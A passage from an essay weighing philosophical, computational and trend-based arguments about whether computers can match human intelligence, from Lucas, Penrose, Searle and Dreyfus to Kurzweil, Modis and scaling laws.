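Adding G to the machine's axioms creates a different machine with a Gödel sentence of its own. Lucas also considered a machine that keeps adding its own Gödel sentences. It would add them according to a rule, so it too would correspond to a formal system and have a Gödel sentence it couldn't prove. Turing had objected that somebody who outdoes one machine in this way has not outdone all machines at once. Lucas replied that this doesn't matter, because whichever machine someone proposes as a model of the mind, he can show that the mind is not that machine.

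The argument goes wrong where Lucas assumes that a person can see that G is true. Gödel's reasoning shows only that G is true if F is consistent. A machine can also prove this, because standard systems of arithmetic can prove that conditional about themselves. To conclude that G is true, the person also has to know that F is consistent. If F is supposed to be a model of her own mind, she has to know that her own reasoning is consistent, and Gödel's second theorem establishes that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. So if she is a consistent machine, she can't prove that G is true either.

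People are not good at telling whether their own reasoning is consistent. The German logician Gottlob Frege spent years deriving arithmetic from what he took to be laws of logic, until Bertrand Russell wrote to him in 1902 that those laws led to a contradiction.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* collects Lucas's replies. One is that our inconsistencies are mistakes, which we give up when we notice them. Another is that in ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent machine could end up asserting anything, whereas people don't generally believe, for example, that they live on Mars. But a contradiction could be buried so deep that nobody has ever drawn a conclusion from it, a possibility Lucas mentioned. People may also reason by a logic in which contradictions don't spread. Lucas also suggested that we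 may have to assume our own consistency in order to think at all, but even if we do, the assumption could be false.

The philosopher Paul Benacerraf pointed out that a system complex enough to model a human mind might be too complex for any human to understand, in which case nobody could work out its Gödel sentence. Lucas answered that other mathematicians and computers could help. Another philosopher, C. H. Whiteley, offered the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula". Everyone else can see that it is true and say so, but Lucas can't without contradicting himself. Nobody would conclude that Lucas has a different kind of mind from the rest of us, so it is hard to see why a machine's inability to assert its own Gödel sentence should show that it differs in kind from a human mind.

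The British physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in two books, published in 1989 and 1994. Reducing Suffering's *Replies to the Lucas-Penrose Argument* summarises his later version. Suppose that a formal system F captures all of a mathematician's reasoning. She knows that her reasoning is sound, so she knows that F is sound. She also knows that F′, which is F plus the assumption that she is F, is sound, and therefore that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true. F′ should be able to prove everything she can work out on the assumption that she is F, but it cannot prove that sentence. So F does not capture all of her reasoning. Here too the problem is the claim that she knows her own reasoning is sound, which is even stronger than the claim that she knows it is consistent.

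Penrose concluded that consciousness must come from quantum processes and that explaining it might take a revolution in physics. Chalmers replies that if the brain uses such processes, people could in principle build something that uses them too. That artificial mind would not be a computer in Turing's sense. The belief that computers will match human intelligence could then be false, even if another kind of machine did match it.

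Even if Lucas was right about minds, his argument would barely affect the belief. He accepted that people might one day build a machine to imitate any particular piece of human thinking, and that machines would outdo human minds at much of it. He denied only that a single machine could do all of it. Most educated adults couldn't answer the question he said the machine would fail either, and he himself called it "niggling".

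### Deutsch's principle is a conjecture

The failure of these arguments doesn't show that a computer can simulate any physical system. The most familiar evidence that it can is that engineers use computers to simulate bridges before building them and cars in wind tunnels. *Quantum gravity computers* treats this as support for Deutsch's principle. In *Your yearly dose of is-the-universe-a-simulation*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson challenges anyone who thinks a computer couldn't simulate the observable universe, even in principle, to say whether people could build devices that solve problems no computer can solve, and if so, how.

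Nielsen (2015), in *The Physical Origin of Universal Computing*, suggests that physicists could try to deduce the principle from the laws of physics if they settle for approximate simulation. Nobody has deduced it. Landgrebe and Smith called it a conjecture as recently as October 2026, in *Why machines will still not rule the world*. But they are materialists, and their main objection is that nobody could obtain the equations and measurements needed to simulate a brain.

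In a 2019 article also titled *The Church-Turing Thesis*, the philosophers Jack Copeland and Oron Shagrir write that they know of no evidence that even the strongest physical version of the thesis is false in the actual universe, but they think it would be "most premature" to call it true. They also describe hypothetical exceptions, such as one from 1981, when Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards showed that a wave obeying the ordinary wave equation can start in a state that a computer can calculate and evolve in a way that no computer can calculate. Nobody knows whether nature allows such a starting state.

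A group led by István Németi in Budapest imagined leaving a computer on Earth to run a program while an observer travels towards a rotating black hole. Gravity slows her clock relative to the computer's so much that the computer's endless future fits into, say, an hour of her time. If the program ever stops, the computer sends her a signal. If the hour passes without one, she knows that the program runs forever, which no Turing machine can work out for every program.

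The argument about the brain only needs a computer that can simulate the features of the brain that matter to intelligence, not one that can simulate every physical system, including black holes. Someone who doubts Deutsch's principle can therefore keep the argument by adopting the narrower and much more plausible premise that a computer can simulate those features. But this premise has to be backed by evidence about brains, because it depends on how much of their detail matters to intelligence.

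An ordinary computer should be able to simulate the signals between neurons if those are all that matter, but it would struggle if thinking also depends on the exact quantum state of every particle. According to *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025), a Turing machine can do whatever a quantum computer can, but needs exponentially more time. If each additional particle doubled the running time, 300 particles would multiply it by about 10 to the power 90, and a brain has something like 10 to the power 26 particles. A calculation that would take longer than the stars will last is logically possible, but it would be unreasonable to call human-level AI possible on that basis. A quantum computer would avoid this exponential slowdown. There is also little evidence that thinking depends on such fine detail, and flight simulators work well without tracking every molecule of air.

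### Searle's Chinese room

In 1980 the American philosopher John Searle, who thought that intelligence had to be biological, published a thought experiment that people often cite as proof that computers can't think. Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself alone in a room with a rule book written in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He looks up the shapes of the characters, follows the rules and passes out other characters, which are excellent answers. The people outside think they are talking to a fluent speaker, but he doesn't understand a word. A computer running a program also handles symbols according to rules, so Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding, however good the answers are.

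A common reply is that Searle is only one part of a system, and that the whole system, including the book and the notes, understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the book, do everything in his head and still not understand Chinese. But the book would be so long that nobody can really imagine having memorised it, so intuitions about what that would be like are weak evidence.

Searle applied his Chinese room argument to a simulated brain. He imagined following rules that told him which valves to open in a network of water pipes, connected like the neurons in a Chinese speaker's brain. The system would give the right answers, but he thought it absurd to say that he or the pipes understood Chinese. He also observed that a simulated rainstorm doesn't leave anyone wet. But a computer that simulates a pocket calculator really adds, and if thinking is more like adding than like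 raining, a simulated brain really thinks.

Whoever is right about Searle's Chinese room, the argument is about understanding. It grants from the start that the room's answers are as good as a native speaker's, so it can't show that a computer would fail to produce them. Searle even agreed that a computer could simulate the brain. In a 1992 passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he wrote that the answer to that question was "demonstrably" yes. His reasoning wrongly treated Church's thesis as a claim about simulation, but the best-known critic of machine understanding still accepted the premise that Lucas and Penrose attacked.

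### What the argument yields

If matching human intelligence means performing as well as people do, the conclusion follows from the premises. A simulation of an educated adult would do as well as that adult at every intellectual task. It would also meet ARC Prize's demanding standard, because it would learn an unfamiliar game in as few moves as the person it copied. It would need a robot's arms to pass Wozniak's coffee test. But it would match only that person, so matching a physicist, a judge and a translator would probably take three simulations.

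If matching human intelligence requires real understanding, as Feser thinks, the argument needs the further premise that anything that works as the brain does also understands as it does. Chalmers accepts a version of this premise, holding that a system with our outputs and our internal computational structure would have the important inner aspects of a mind. Searle rejected this view.

The argument supports only the claim that human-level AI is possible in principle, whether or not "intelligence" means performance. If it does mean performance, the argument supports that claim well, because the brain is very probably physical and nobody has found anything in it that a computer couldn't simulate.

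The claim is still not self-evident, even in Audi's weaker sense. The step from the premises to the conclusion is nearly self-evident, since someone who grants that the brain is a physical system that does all our thinking, and that a computer can simulate any physical system, can hardly deny that a computer could do the brain's work. But someone who sides with Descartes about the mind, or with Penrose about physics, would need evidence to be persuaded otherwise.

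The physicist Michael Nielsen writes in *Interesting problems* that Deutsch's principle looks "deceptively obvious" and that most educated adults in the West believe it without realising it. Deutsch classed it as an empirical principle, like the conservation of energy. He saw no logical reason to rule out a physical device that computes things Turing's machine can't. He thought that even pocket calculators work only because the laws of physics happen to allow objects that add and multiply. Under other laws, people might still have known about addition and used it in proofs without being able to calculate sums.

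## Whether people could find out how to build it

Even if a computer could do everything a brain does, people might never work out how to build one that does. The American philosopher Jerry Fodor pointed out in 2005 that flying pigs are possible in principle too, and said that being possible in principle is of no practical use.

Several critics doubt that human-level AI is achievable, though they don't claim that minds are supernatural. Their arguments are easier to judge now than when they first appeared, because each implies that machines will fail at something specific, and machines have become advanced enough that researchers can test those predictions.

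### The argument from evolution

Chalmers supported his emulation argument with a second one. Evolution produced human-level intelligence without intelligence or forethought. Engineers have both, so they should be able to produce it too, and much faster. The roboticist Hans Moravec made a similar point about flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible long before anybody built an aeroplane.

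Nobody could have observed evolution failing to produce human-level intelligence on their own planet. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) describes a universe in which such intelligence evolves on only one in 10 to the power 1,000 planets with life. Everyone there who asks how likely intelligence was to evolve lives on one of those planets, so they all find that evolution produced their ancestors. They would find the same if intelligence evolved on most planets with life. Our own existence is therefore a poor basis for estimating how likely evolution is to produce human-level intelligence.

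How much this damages the argument depends partly on an unresolved dispute about what we can infer from our own existence. One view, the self-indication assumption, is that your existence favours theories on which there are more observers. There are far more observers if intelligence evolves easily, so the objection loses its force if this view is right. But the view favours easy evolution almost before we consider any fossil evidence, which some people find hard to accept.

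The objection is also weaker against evidence that a lucky planet wouldn't have to contain. Observers will always find that their own ancestors became intelligent, but they won't necessarily find intelligent octopuses too. Our last common ancestor with octopuses was something like a flatworm, so considerable intelligence evolved more than once from a very simple nervous system. In slides on the same problem, Shulman points out that the step from the level of a chimpanzee or a crow to ours may still have been a fluke, or the flatworm may have had an unusually improvable nervous system. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that, without the self-indication assumption, intelligence could still be extremely hard to evolve. But they think the evidence rules out enough of the ways this could be true that evolution should make us somewhat more confident about AI.

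Even if intelligence evolves easily, engineers can't simply rerun evolution. Shulman and Bostrom assumed that all the animals alive at one time have roughly 10 to the power 25 neurons between them. They estimated that simulating that many neurons over a billion years of evolution, in a single year, would take between 10 to the power 31 and 10 to the power 44 operations per second, depending on how much detail each simulated neuron needs. The fastest supercomputer at the time ran at 10 to the power 16, and they calculated that another century of progress at the usual rate wouldn't close the gap. Engineers could greatly reduce the computation by leaving out processes unrelated to intelligence, such as the arms race between immune systems and parasites. But Shulman and Bostrom couldn't say whether the reduction would be a factor of 10 to the power 5 or 10 to the power 25.

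So the argument depends on engineers finding a shorter route than evolution took, and evolution is not evidence that they will. In 2012, confidence that they would was based mostly on optimism. Since then, engineers have trained machines to hold conversations and prove theorems without rerunning evolution, which is much better evidence of what engineers can do. The evolution argument is now most useful for abilities that machines still lack. For example, if nobody has built a machine that keeps learning a job for forty years, we still know that a physical process has produced a brain that does so on about 20 watts.

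### Dreyfus on what nobody writes down

The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that people rely on a background of understanding that they couldn't put into words. For example, a dinner guest whose host remarks at eleven at night that it's getting late knows that she should probably go home. A passenger who hears the same remark on a railway platform knows that it's about the train. A programmer could write a rule for each case, but the computer would then need more rules to determine which rule applies, and further rules for applying those. Dreyfus thought that people escape this regress because they aren't following rules. They have bodies, needs and an upbringing, so some things strike them as relevant.

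Most AI researchers of the time were writing explicit facts and rules. Dreyfus's argument implied that their programs would keep failing in ordinary situations that nobody had thought to describe, and they did. The Cyc project began paying people in 1984 to type in common sense piece by piece, and decades later it had not come close to human-level AI.

The best reply is that nobody has to write the background down. Dreyfus argued against the idea that the mind follows rules for manipulating symbols. As Chalmers pointed out, Dreyfus allowed that the brain might be another kind of mechanism, such as a network of simple connected units, which engineers can also build. A language model is a network of this kind. It learns what "it's getting late" usually means from an enormous amount of text, without anyone giving it a rule.

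Dreyfus and his brother Stuart argued in *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (1988) that a network would generalise as people do only if it shared our needs, desires and emotions and had a humanlike body. If so, a model without a body should keep misjudging what matters in everyday conversation. But GPT-4.5 did well in the five-minute imitation game. Five minutes isn't long, but a program that couldn't tell what was relevant would give itself away within a minute. Dreyfus was right about the method most researchers were using in 1972, but wrong to think that written conversation requires a body. He may still be right that a body is needed for tasks people learn with their hands.

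### Larson on good guesses

Erik Larson's objection is about how people come up with explanations. If you come home to a wet kitchen floor, you might suspect the dishwasher, the dog or a burst pipe. You don't consider that a neighbour might have broken in to wash it, although that would explain the puddle equally well. Philosophers call this reasoning abduction, or inference to the best explanation. It differs from deduction because the wet floor doesn't logically imply a leak, and from induction, if that means generalising from past cases, because you can arrive at the right explanation for something you have never seen before.

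In *Artificial Intelligence: Unseating the Inevitability Narrative* (2021), a sympathetic review of Larson's book, the mathematician and intelligent design defender William Dembski explains the argument that the range of possible hypotheses is virtually infinite, that people somehow pick out the few relevant ones, and that nobody has any idea how to make a computer do the same. Larson compares AI researchers to the drunk who looks for his keys under a lamp post because that is where the light is. He doesn't say that human-level AI is impossible, only that it is an open question and that nobody has grounds for treating it as a certainty.

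One of Larson's examples was the Winograd schema, a sentence with an ambiguous pronoun, such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big." People know at once that "it" is the trophy, and that it would be the suitcase if the last word were "small". Dembski reports that machines did no better than chance on these, but a model trained in 2019 had already got about 90 percent of a standard set right.

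Mathematics is a harder test of abduction. The Navier–Stokes problem is whether a smooth three-dimensional flow of fluid always stays smooth, or whether its speed can become infinite somewhere. Mathematicians had failed to solve it for generations before an OpenAI model did in 2026. Deduction can confirm that each step of a proof follows from the ones before, but a mathematician still has to guess which of infinitely many intermediate statements are both true and useful. This kind of guessing is very like the ability that Larson thought nobody knew how to give a machine.

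A defender of Larson could say that mathematics is a special case, because a bad guess soon leads to a contradiction or a gap, whereas a detective may never find out that a theory is wrong. The games in ARC-AGI-3 are a little closer to detective work, because the player has to act, see what happens and form a theory of the rules. In the more generous set-up, Astra usually needed fewer moves than the median human, so it can't have been trying every conceivable theory in turn. Unlike a murder inquiry, though, the games have fixed rules.

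Larson's point about certainty has held up better than his point about abduction. He was right that nobody in 2021 had a theory of how machines could make good guesses, and that progress at chess and Go didn't show that machines would make them. Engineers have since trained machines to make some kinds of good guess without such a theory. That makes it more likely that they can train machines to make the other kinds, but doesn't guarantee it.

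### A proof that learning from people is too hard

A large enough neural network can represent almost any fixed relationship between inputs and outputs. Landgrebe and Smith, who think human-level AI is impossible, accept this but object that it doesn't show training would ever find the right network. In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026), the Toronto computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy sorts well-known arguments against language models by the kind of limit they assert. He reports that a surprising number come down to this objection, that a machine could have the ability but couldn't learn it from a feasible amount of data.

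Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, offered a mathematical proof of it. They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who wants to build a program that behaves like a person, and they make her job far easier than a real engineer's:

- She can collect examples of situations and of what people do in them, and the examples contain no errors or bias.
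- She can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet.
- She knows that a program that behaves in a human way exists and that her computer has room for it.
- She succeeds if she has a reasonable chance of finding a program that does slightly better than guessing. If people might do 10 out of 1,000 possible things in some situation, a random guess is human-like 1 percent of the time, and her program only has to beat 1 percent.

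"Slightly better" means better than guessing by at least 1 divided by some fixed power of *n*, where *n* is the number of bits it takes to describe a situation. This keeps the margin from shrinking too fast as situations get more complicated.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that the task is intractable, meaning that a method exists in principle but the resources it needs grow extremely fast as the situations become more complex. A twelve-letter description takes about 100 bits. If each bit doubled the work, a computer doing a billion billion steps per second would need about 40,000 years.

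The proof works by contradiction:

1. Take a puzzle in which you receive strings of bits, each with a label of 0 or 1. You know that either some short, fast program predicts every label, or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. You have to say which. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that this puzzle is intractable, given standard assumptions about which problems are hard.
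2. Suppose Dr Ingenia had a fast method for learning human behaviour. Give it the puzzle's strings as if they were situations, and the labels as if they were what people did.
3. Test the resulting program on fresh strings. If it beats guessing, the labels are predictable. If it doesn't, they aren't.
4. This would solve the puzzle quickly, which is impossible. So she has no such method.

The mistake is in the second step. A method that can learn human behaviour might be useless on the puzzle, where the labels can come from anything, including a code designed to look random. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that human behaviour is highly structured. People's chess moves, for instance, obey the rules of chess. The proof shows only that no method can learn every pattern that a fast process could produce,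 which computer scientists have known since the 1980s. If the argument ruled out learning human behaviour, it would also rule out learning to sort the photographs in ImageNet, which a neural network learned to classify in 2012, or even to tell bright pictures from dark ones. The journal that published the proof has since published Guerzhoy's criticism.

Results about the worst case often have little bearing on practice. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) describes a theorem by Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest, who showed that, on standard assumptions, training a network with two hidden units and one output unit is intractable in the worst case. Engineers still train networks with billions of connections, because the cases they care about are not the worst ones.

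Somebody could try to repair the proof by pointing out that people can follow almost any procedure with pen and paper, including ones that scramble their input. Guerzhoy replies that the scrambling would be easier to learn if the examples included the written steps, and that computer code for such procedures probably already exists. He does not claim to have proved that human behaviour is learnable.

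Van Rooij and colleagues predict that AI systems produced in the next few decades will be wrong in exponentially many situations, and that any system that seems human-like will turn out to be a "decoy" under rigorous testing. Van Rooij and Guest still held this view in 2026, in a journal article that Radboud University announced. These predictions can be checked, and testers do keep finding odd failures. But van Rooij and colleagues also say that existing systems don't meet even the low standard they set for Dr Ingenia. This is hard to believe, because what a person writes next is human behaviour, and language models predict it far better than chance.

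Dr Ingenia has to produce behaviour that resembles what people do, which is also the wrong target for judging whether computers will match human intelligence. A machine that matches us has to do as well as people, but it may work quite differently. Imitation can't explain how a model solved Navier–Stokes, because there was no human solution to imitate.

Van Rooij and colleagues also argue, without relying on the proof, that anyone who says a search is bound to succeed has to show that a workable way of searching exists and that they have it. That is reasonable to ask of someone who claims certainty, but too much to ask of someone who merely expects success, since chemists often find new drugs without first showing this. Guerzhoy agrees with them that nobody has proved AGI to be inevitable.

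Some sceptics go further and suspect that no physical process could produce human-level language in a reasonable time. Guerzhoy points out that evolution, a physical process, did produce it. These sceptics must either give up the standard assumption about which problems are hard or believe that something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth, which is the lucky-planet possibility that Shulman and Bostrom describe.

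A much narrower limit has also been proved. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, consider a system that never makes a false claim and whose users assume that it never does. The system may answer "don't know". They describe a program that asks the system whether the program will always stop. If the system says yes, the program runs forever, and otherwise it stops at once. A system that is never wrong can't say yes, so the program stops. Users who trust the system can work this out, but the system can't give that answer. The system therefore falls short of human-level reasoning if that means solving every problem that a human can provably solve. The proof is Lucas's argument with its hidden assumption stated. It doesn't rule out a machine that matches an educated adult, because educated adults often make false claims.

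### Landgrebe and Smith on a world that won't repeat itself

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argued in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022) that human-level AI is mathematically impossible. Their argument, which they restated in October 2026, starts from the fact that computers run algorithms and every algorithm implements a mathematical model. They say that human intelligence comes from a complex system, a living organism in a changing environment, and that mathematics can model such systems only partially, mainly because they are not ergodic.

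A process is ergodic if following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases. In an undisturbed bottle of water, each molecule eventually spends equal time in every part of the bottle, so you can learn how all the molecules are spread out by following one. Landgrebe and Smith illustrate a non-ergodic process with a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round, a coin toss multiplies your wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6. The average of the two is 1.05, so a large group of players should expect its total wealth to grow by 5 percent a round. But over time each player wins about as often as she loses, and a win and a loss together multiply her wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so it shrinks by about 5 percent a round. If everyone starts with £100, then after 100 rounds the expected average is about £13,000, while the typical player has 52p. A few very lucky players account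 for nearly all of the expected money.

A group's average is a poor guide to one member's future, and Landgrebe and Smith think machine learning has a similar problem. Training adjusts a model until its average error on past examples is small, but that average indicates how large the error will be in use only if new cases come from the same distribution as the old ones. Because conversations and societies keep turning into something new, Landgrebe and Smith conclude that no sample of past human behaviour could be adequate.

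This establishes that machine learning comes with no guarantee, but people often manage without one. A driver who learned in Leeds has no guarantee that she can cope with the traffic in Lagos, but she will probably get better at it. A non-ergodic process can also be possible to model, since the gamble is non-ergodic and takes three lines to analyse. Landgrebe and Smith accept that the gamble is simple, but say that real complex systems lack its recurring patterns. Everyday life is full of recurring patterns, though, and only experiment can settle whether there are enough of them for a machine to learn from.

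Their account of people also weakens their conclusion. They hold that the human brain responds adequately to non-ergodic processes without preparation, and that this ability is intelligence. They are also materialists, so they believe that a physical object can cope with an unpredictable world without first having a complete mathematical model of it, and it isn't clear why a machine should need one. They could answer that engineers would need a model of the brain to copy the ability, but evolution produced the ability without such a model, and OpenAI didn't need one to train Astra.

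Landgrebe and Smith predict that machines will fail if testers keep writing new problems and keep them out of the training data, because machines can't deal with material unlike what they trained on. They attribute much of the success on published tests to questions that have leaked into that data. A leak can't explain the Navier–Stokes result, because nobody had a proof to leak. They could reply that their argument is about complex systems, and that mathematics is what they call a logic system, one that explicit equations capture. That reply is consistent, but in earlier work they also argued that machines couldn't handle the shifting contexts and intentions of dialogue, and GPT-4.5's success in conversation counts against that claim.

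They could more easily be right about practical intelligence, the unconscious know-how that guides most of what people do. They think no machine can acquire it, because nobody could ever supply the training data.

### What remains untested

Most of the failures these critics predicted in conversation and reasoning have not happened. People can therefore probably build machines that match an educated adult at intellectual work that has a clear goal and a way to check the answer. There is less evidence about other kinds of work.

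One gap is continual learning, the ability to keep acquiring skills and memories for months or years. Even Forrester conceded that Astra still learns only within a session. Part of the problem may lie in the software around the model, since Astra did far better on ARC-AGI-3 when it preserved the model's hidden reasoning. But that result involved remembering reasoning during a game, which is very different from becoming a better lawyer over ten years.

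Physical work is another. None of the main test results published for Astra involves a body, so they don't show whether a machine could pass Wozniak's coffee test. Making coffee is hardly an intellectual task, so it could reasonably be left out here, but it is harder to leave out surgery or a geologist's decision about where to dig. If Dreyfus was right about bodies, machines should struggle with this kind of work.

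Open-ended projects are difficult to test because part of the job is deciding what to aim for. Solving Navier–Stokes was very hard, but everyone knew what would count as a solution. The closest published evidence on such projects is Astra's middling scores on long office tasks. Those scores reflect real failures, but only by one model, and they don't show that a later model will fail too.

A more informative test would be to give a system an unfamiliar job for a year, with no retraining and colleagues and customers who keep changing their minds. A competent new employee would be much better at the job by the end of the year. Landgrebe and Smith should expect the system not to improve, and probably to get worse.

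## The argument from rising trends

Many people expect human-level AI without any idea how anyone will build it. They extend the trend of past progress and look for the year it passes human ability. Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science fiction writer, argued in 1983 that machines would inevitably transform human life beyond recognition. According to Fisher and Severini, he was less sure of the means, which he called "not important".

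People usually move from thinking that human-level machine intelligence is achievable to expecting it by extrapolating in this way. Someone who can't name the missing inventions can still expect them to arrive on schedule, because the earlier ones did. Whether that expectation is reasonable depends on how long the trend will last and how closely the rising quantity is related to intelligence.

### From coal to computer chips

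In *A Law of Acceleration* (1904), the American historian Henry Adams applied the method to coal, observing that world output had doubled roughly every ten years since 1840. Growth like this, which multiplies a quantity by the same factor in each equal period, is exponential. Adams checked his rule against steamships. A traveller in 1905 could cross the ocean on a ship with 30,000 horsepower, and halving that figure every ten years gave 234 horsepower for 1835, which he considered accurate enough. He then applied the rule, with adjustments, to the whole of history, and predicted that every American who lived to the year 2000 would know how to control unlimited power. By 1909 he had extended his law to thought, and Fisher and Severini report that he expected progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

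Adams had sixty years of supporting data. But world coal output didn't double again in the next twenty years, and over the whole twentieth century it grew only five- or sixfold, whereas ten more doublings would have multiplied it by about a thousand.

Gordon Moore, who later cofounded Intel, was much more successful. In 1965 he noticed that the number of transistors, or tiny switches, on a computer chip was doubling every year. In 1975 he revised this to every two years, and the trend lasted for decades, partly because chipmakers treated it as a target. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a book chapter about predictions of this kind, the number of transistors on a chip grew about two-million-fold between 1971 and 2014.

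Moore's law is about switches, so using it to predict human-level AI requires an estimate of how much computing power thinking takes. Moravec made one in 1998, starting from the retina, the nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robot builders already had programs that did similar work, such as detecting edges and movement. He estimated that a computer would need about a billion instructions per second to match it. The brain weighs roughly 75,000 times as much as the retinal tissue he used for comparison, so he put the whole brain at about 10 to the power 14 instructions per second. He expected cheap machines with that much power in the 2020s.

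In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, the American inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001) multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second for each connection. The result, 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, is 200 times Moravec's figure, but Kurzweil pointed out that even much larger errors would move the date when computers match the brain by only a few years. If computing power doubles every year, a factor of 200 adds less than eight years. Much of the appeal of exponential trends is that almost any guess about the brain gives nearly the same date, as long as the trend lasts.

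In The Technium, the technology writer Kevin Kelly calls such comparisons "very crude". Kurzweil himself accepted that a machine with the brain's computing power would also need the right software to have the brain's abilities, so he needed a broader argument.

### Kurzweil's cascade

Kurzweil's argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Any particular technology improves along an S-curve. Progress is slow, then rapid, and then levels off as the technology nears its limits.
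2. When that happens, people switch to a new technology with more room to improve.
3. The S-curves therefore form a cascade, in which each takes over from the one before, and overall progress stays exponential.
4. The brain's capacity is fixed, and an exponential trend eventually passes any fixed level.
5. Brain scanners improve in the same way, so scientists will be able to copy the brain's design and get the software from it.
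6. So computers will match human intelligence.

His best evidence was a graph of 49 calculators and computers, showing how much computing a thousand dollars bought over the twentieth century. The machines used five technologies in turn: electromechanical parts, relays, vacuum tubes, single transistors and chips. Computing power per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by 2001. This is far better evidence than Adams had, because the trend had already continued through four changes of technology.

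Kurzweil expected transistors to stop shrinking by 2019 and engineers to start building chips upwards instead, and they have done so. The number of transistors on the most advanced chips is still doubling about every two years. But *Machines of Loving Grace* reports that Tsu-Jae King Liu, an engineer and Intel board member, said the cost per transistor has gone up in the most recent generations. So Moore's law has ended if it is about cost, which is what Kurzweil cared about.

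Kurzweil also offered a mathematical model in which computing power grows in proportion to people's knowledge of how to build computers, and new knowledge arrives in proportion to computing power, because people use computers to design computers. Both then grow exponentially, like money at compound interest. The model assumes that a given amount of computing power always yields the same amount of new knowledge. If the yield halved each time the stock of knowledge doubled, this would cancel out the gain in computing power, and progress would be linear instead of exponential.

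Research on chips has become less productive. A team led by the economist Nicholas Bloom found in 2020 that keeping Moore's law going took about 18 times as much research effort as in 1971. Transistor counts kept doubling because companies kept adding money and researchers. Kurzweil could reply that a fuller version of his model already includes growing spending. But then the trend continues only if spending keeps growing.

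Kurzweil also supported the cascade with a list of milestones in the history of life and technology, which seem to arrive faster and faster. It took five thousand years to get from the horse-drawn cart to the car, and less than a century to get from the car to the Moon. This evidence is much weaker, partly because the list omits gunpowder, the germ theory of disease and the periodic table, none of which fits the pattern. People also remember the recent past in more detail, so recent milestones seem closer together. *Machines of Loving Grace* illustrates this with a game in which you name a real person from each century, going backwards. Most players manage easily back to about 1600 but get stuck a little further back, even though plenty of people were alive in the twelfth century.

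### Modis and the ceiling

The physicist Theodore Modis thinks that growth in nature is never exponential for long. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, describes it with the logistic function, which gives an S-curve:

X(t) = M / (1 + e^(−a(t − t₀)))

Here M is the ceiling, t₀ is the time when the quantity reaches half of M, and a sets how steep the curve is. The quantity grows at a rate proportional to both its current size and the distance left to the ceiling. When rabbits arrive in a fenced field, the population grows slowly at first because there are few rabbits to breed, and slowly at the end because little grass is left.

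An S-curve looks just like an exponential curve early on. Suppose that one quantity starts at 1 and doubles every year, and that two others start at 1 and grow at almost exactly the same initial pace, one towards a ceiling of 100 and the other towards a ceiling of 10,000:

| Years | No ceiling | Ceiling of 100 | Ceiling of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 8 | 7.5 | 8.0 |
| 7 | 128 | 56 | 126 |
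| 10 | 1,024 | 91 | 929 |
| 14 | 16,384 | 99 | 6,210 |

After three years, anyone whose measurements are off by 10 percent can't tell the three apart. After seven years the low ceiling is obvious, but the high one still can't be detected. A ceiling can stay hidden for a very long time. Modis found that an exponential curve fitted total American oil production from 1859 to 1951 about as well as an S-curve did. After 1951 the exponential fit got steadily worse.

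Modis knew about Kurzweil's cascade, and his answer is that the small S-curves fit inside one big S-curve, which has a ceiling of its own. In the first half of the big curve, each technology lasts longer than the last, and in the second half each lasts a shorter time. Kurzweil takes the ever quicker succession of technologies as a sign that progress is accelerating. For Modis it can equally be a sign that progress is running out. He imagines a labourer loading boxes at a computer factory, who notices that the names on the boxes change three times as often as they used to. By Modis's calculation, the labourer could conclude that the technology is about 87 percent exhausted. (He should probably check first whether the company has hired a new marketing department.)

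In a later article, *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis points out that an exponential trend would have produced major milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and that none appeared. Others might count the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, so the result depends on which events are included as milestones.

Modis has had trouble identifying ceilings himself. In the 2012 chapter he wrote that internet use in the United States had already reached its ceiling, at 72 percent of the population, and that in the European Union it shouldn't rise much above 67 percent. More than nine in ten Americans now use the internet. He allowed for a new S-curve after a decade or so of slow growth, but one S-curve following another is hard to distinguish from Kurzweil's cascade.

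So Modis is right that exponential growth ends, but this gives us little idea when. Computers could still match human intelligence if their progress follows an S-curve whose ceiling is above human ability. In mathematics the ceiling is evidently above the ability of nearly everyone alive, judging by GPT-6 Astra's results on FrontierMath. Nobody knows where the ceilings are for other kinds of work.

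### What people are measuring now

Kurzweil extrapolated hardware and hoped that the software would follow. Researchers can now extrapolate the performance of AI itself.

The closest thing to a law behind the trend is a set of regularities known as scaling laws. In 2020 a team at OpenAI led by Jared Kaplan found that a language model's error in predicting the next word falls smoothly as developers increase the model's size, the amount of text it learns from and the computation used to train it. Each tenfold increase in computation cut the error by roughly a tenth. This let companies spend huge sums on training with some confidence about what they would get. But each further improvement of that size takes ten times as much computation as the one before, and nobody can work out from a model's prediction error whether it will be able to draft a contract. Nobody fully understands why the laws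 hold, as Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* acknowledges while defending extrapolation.

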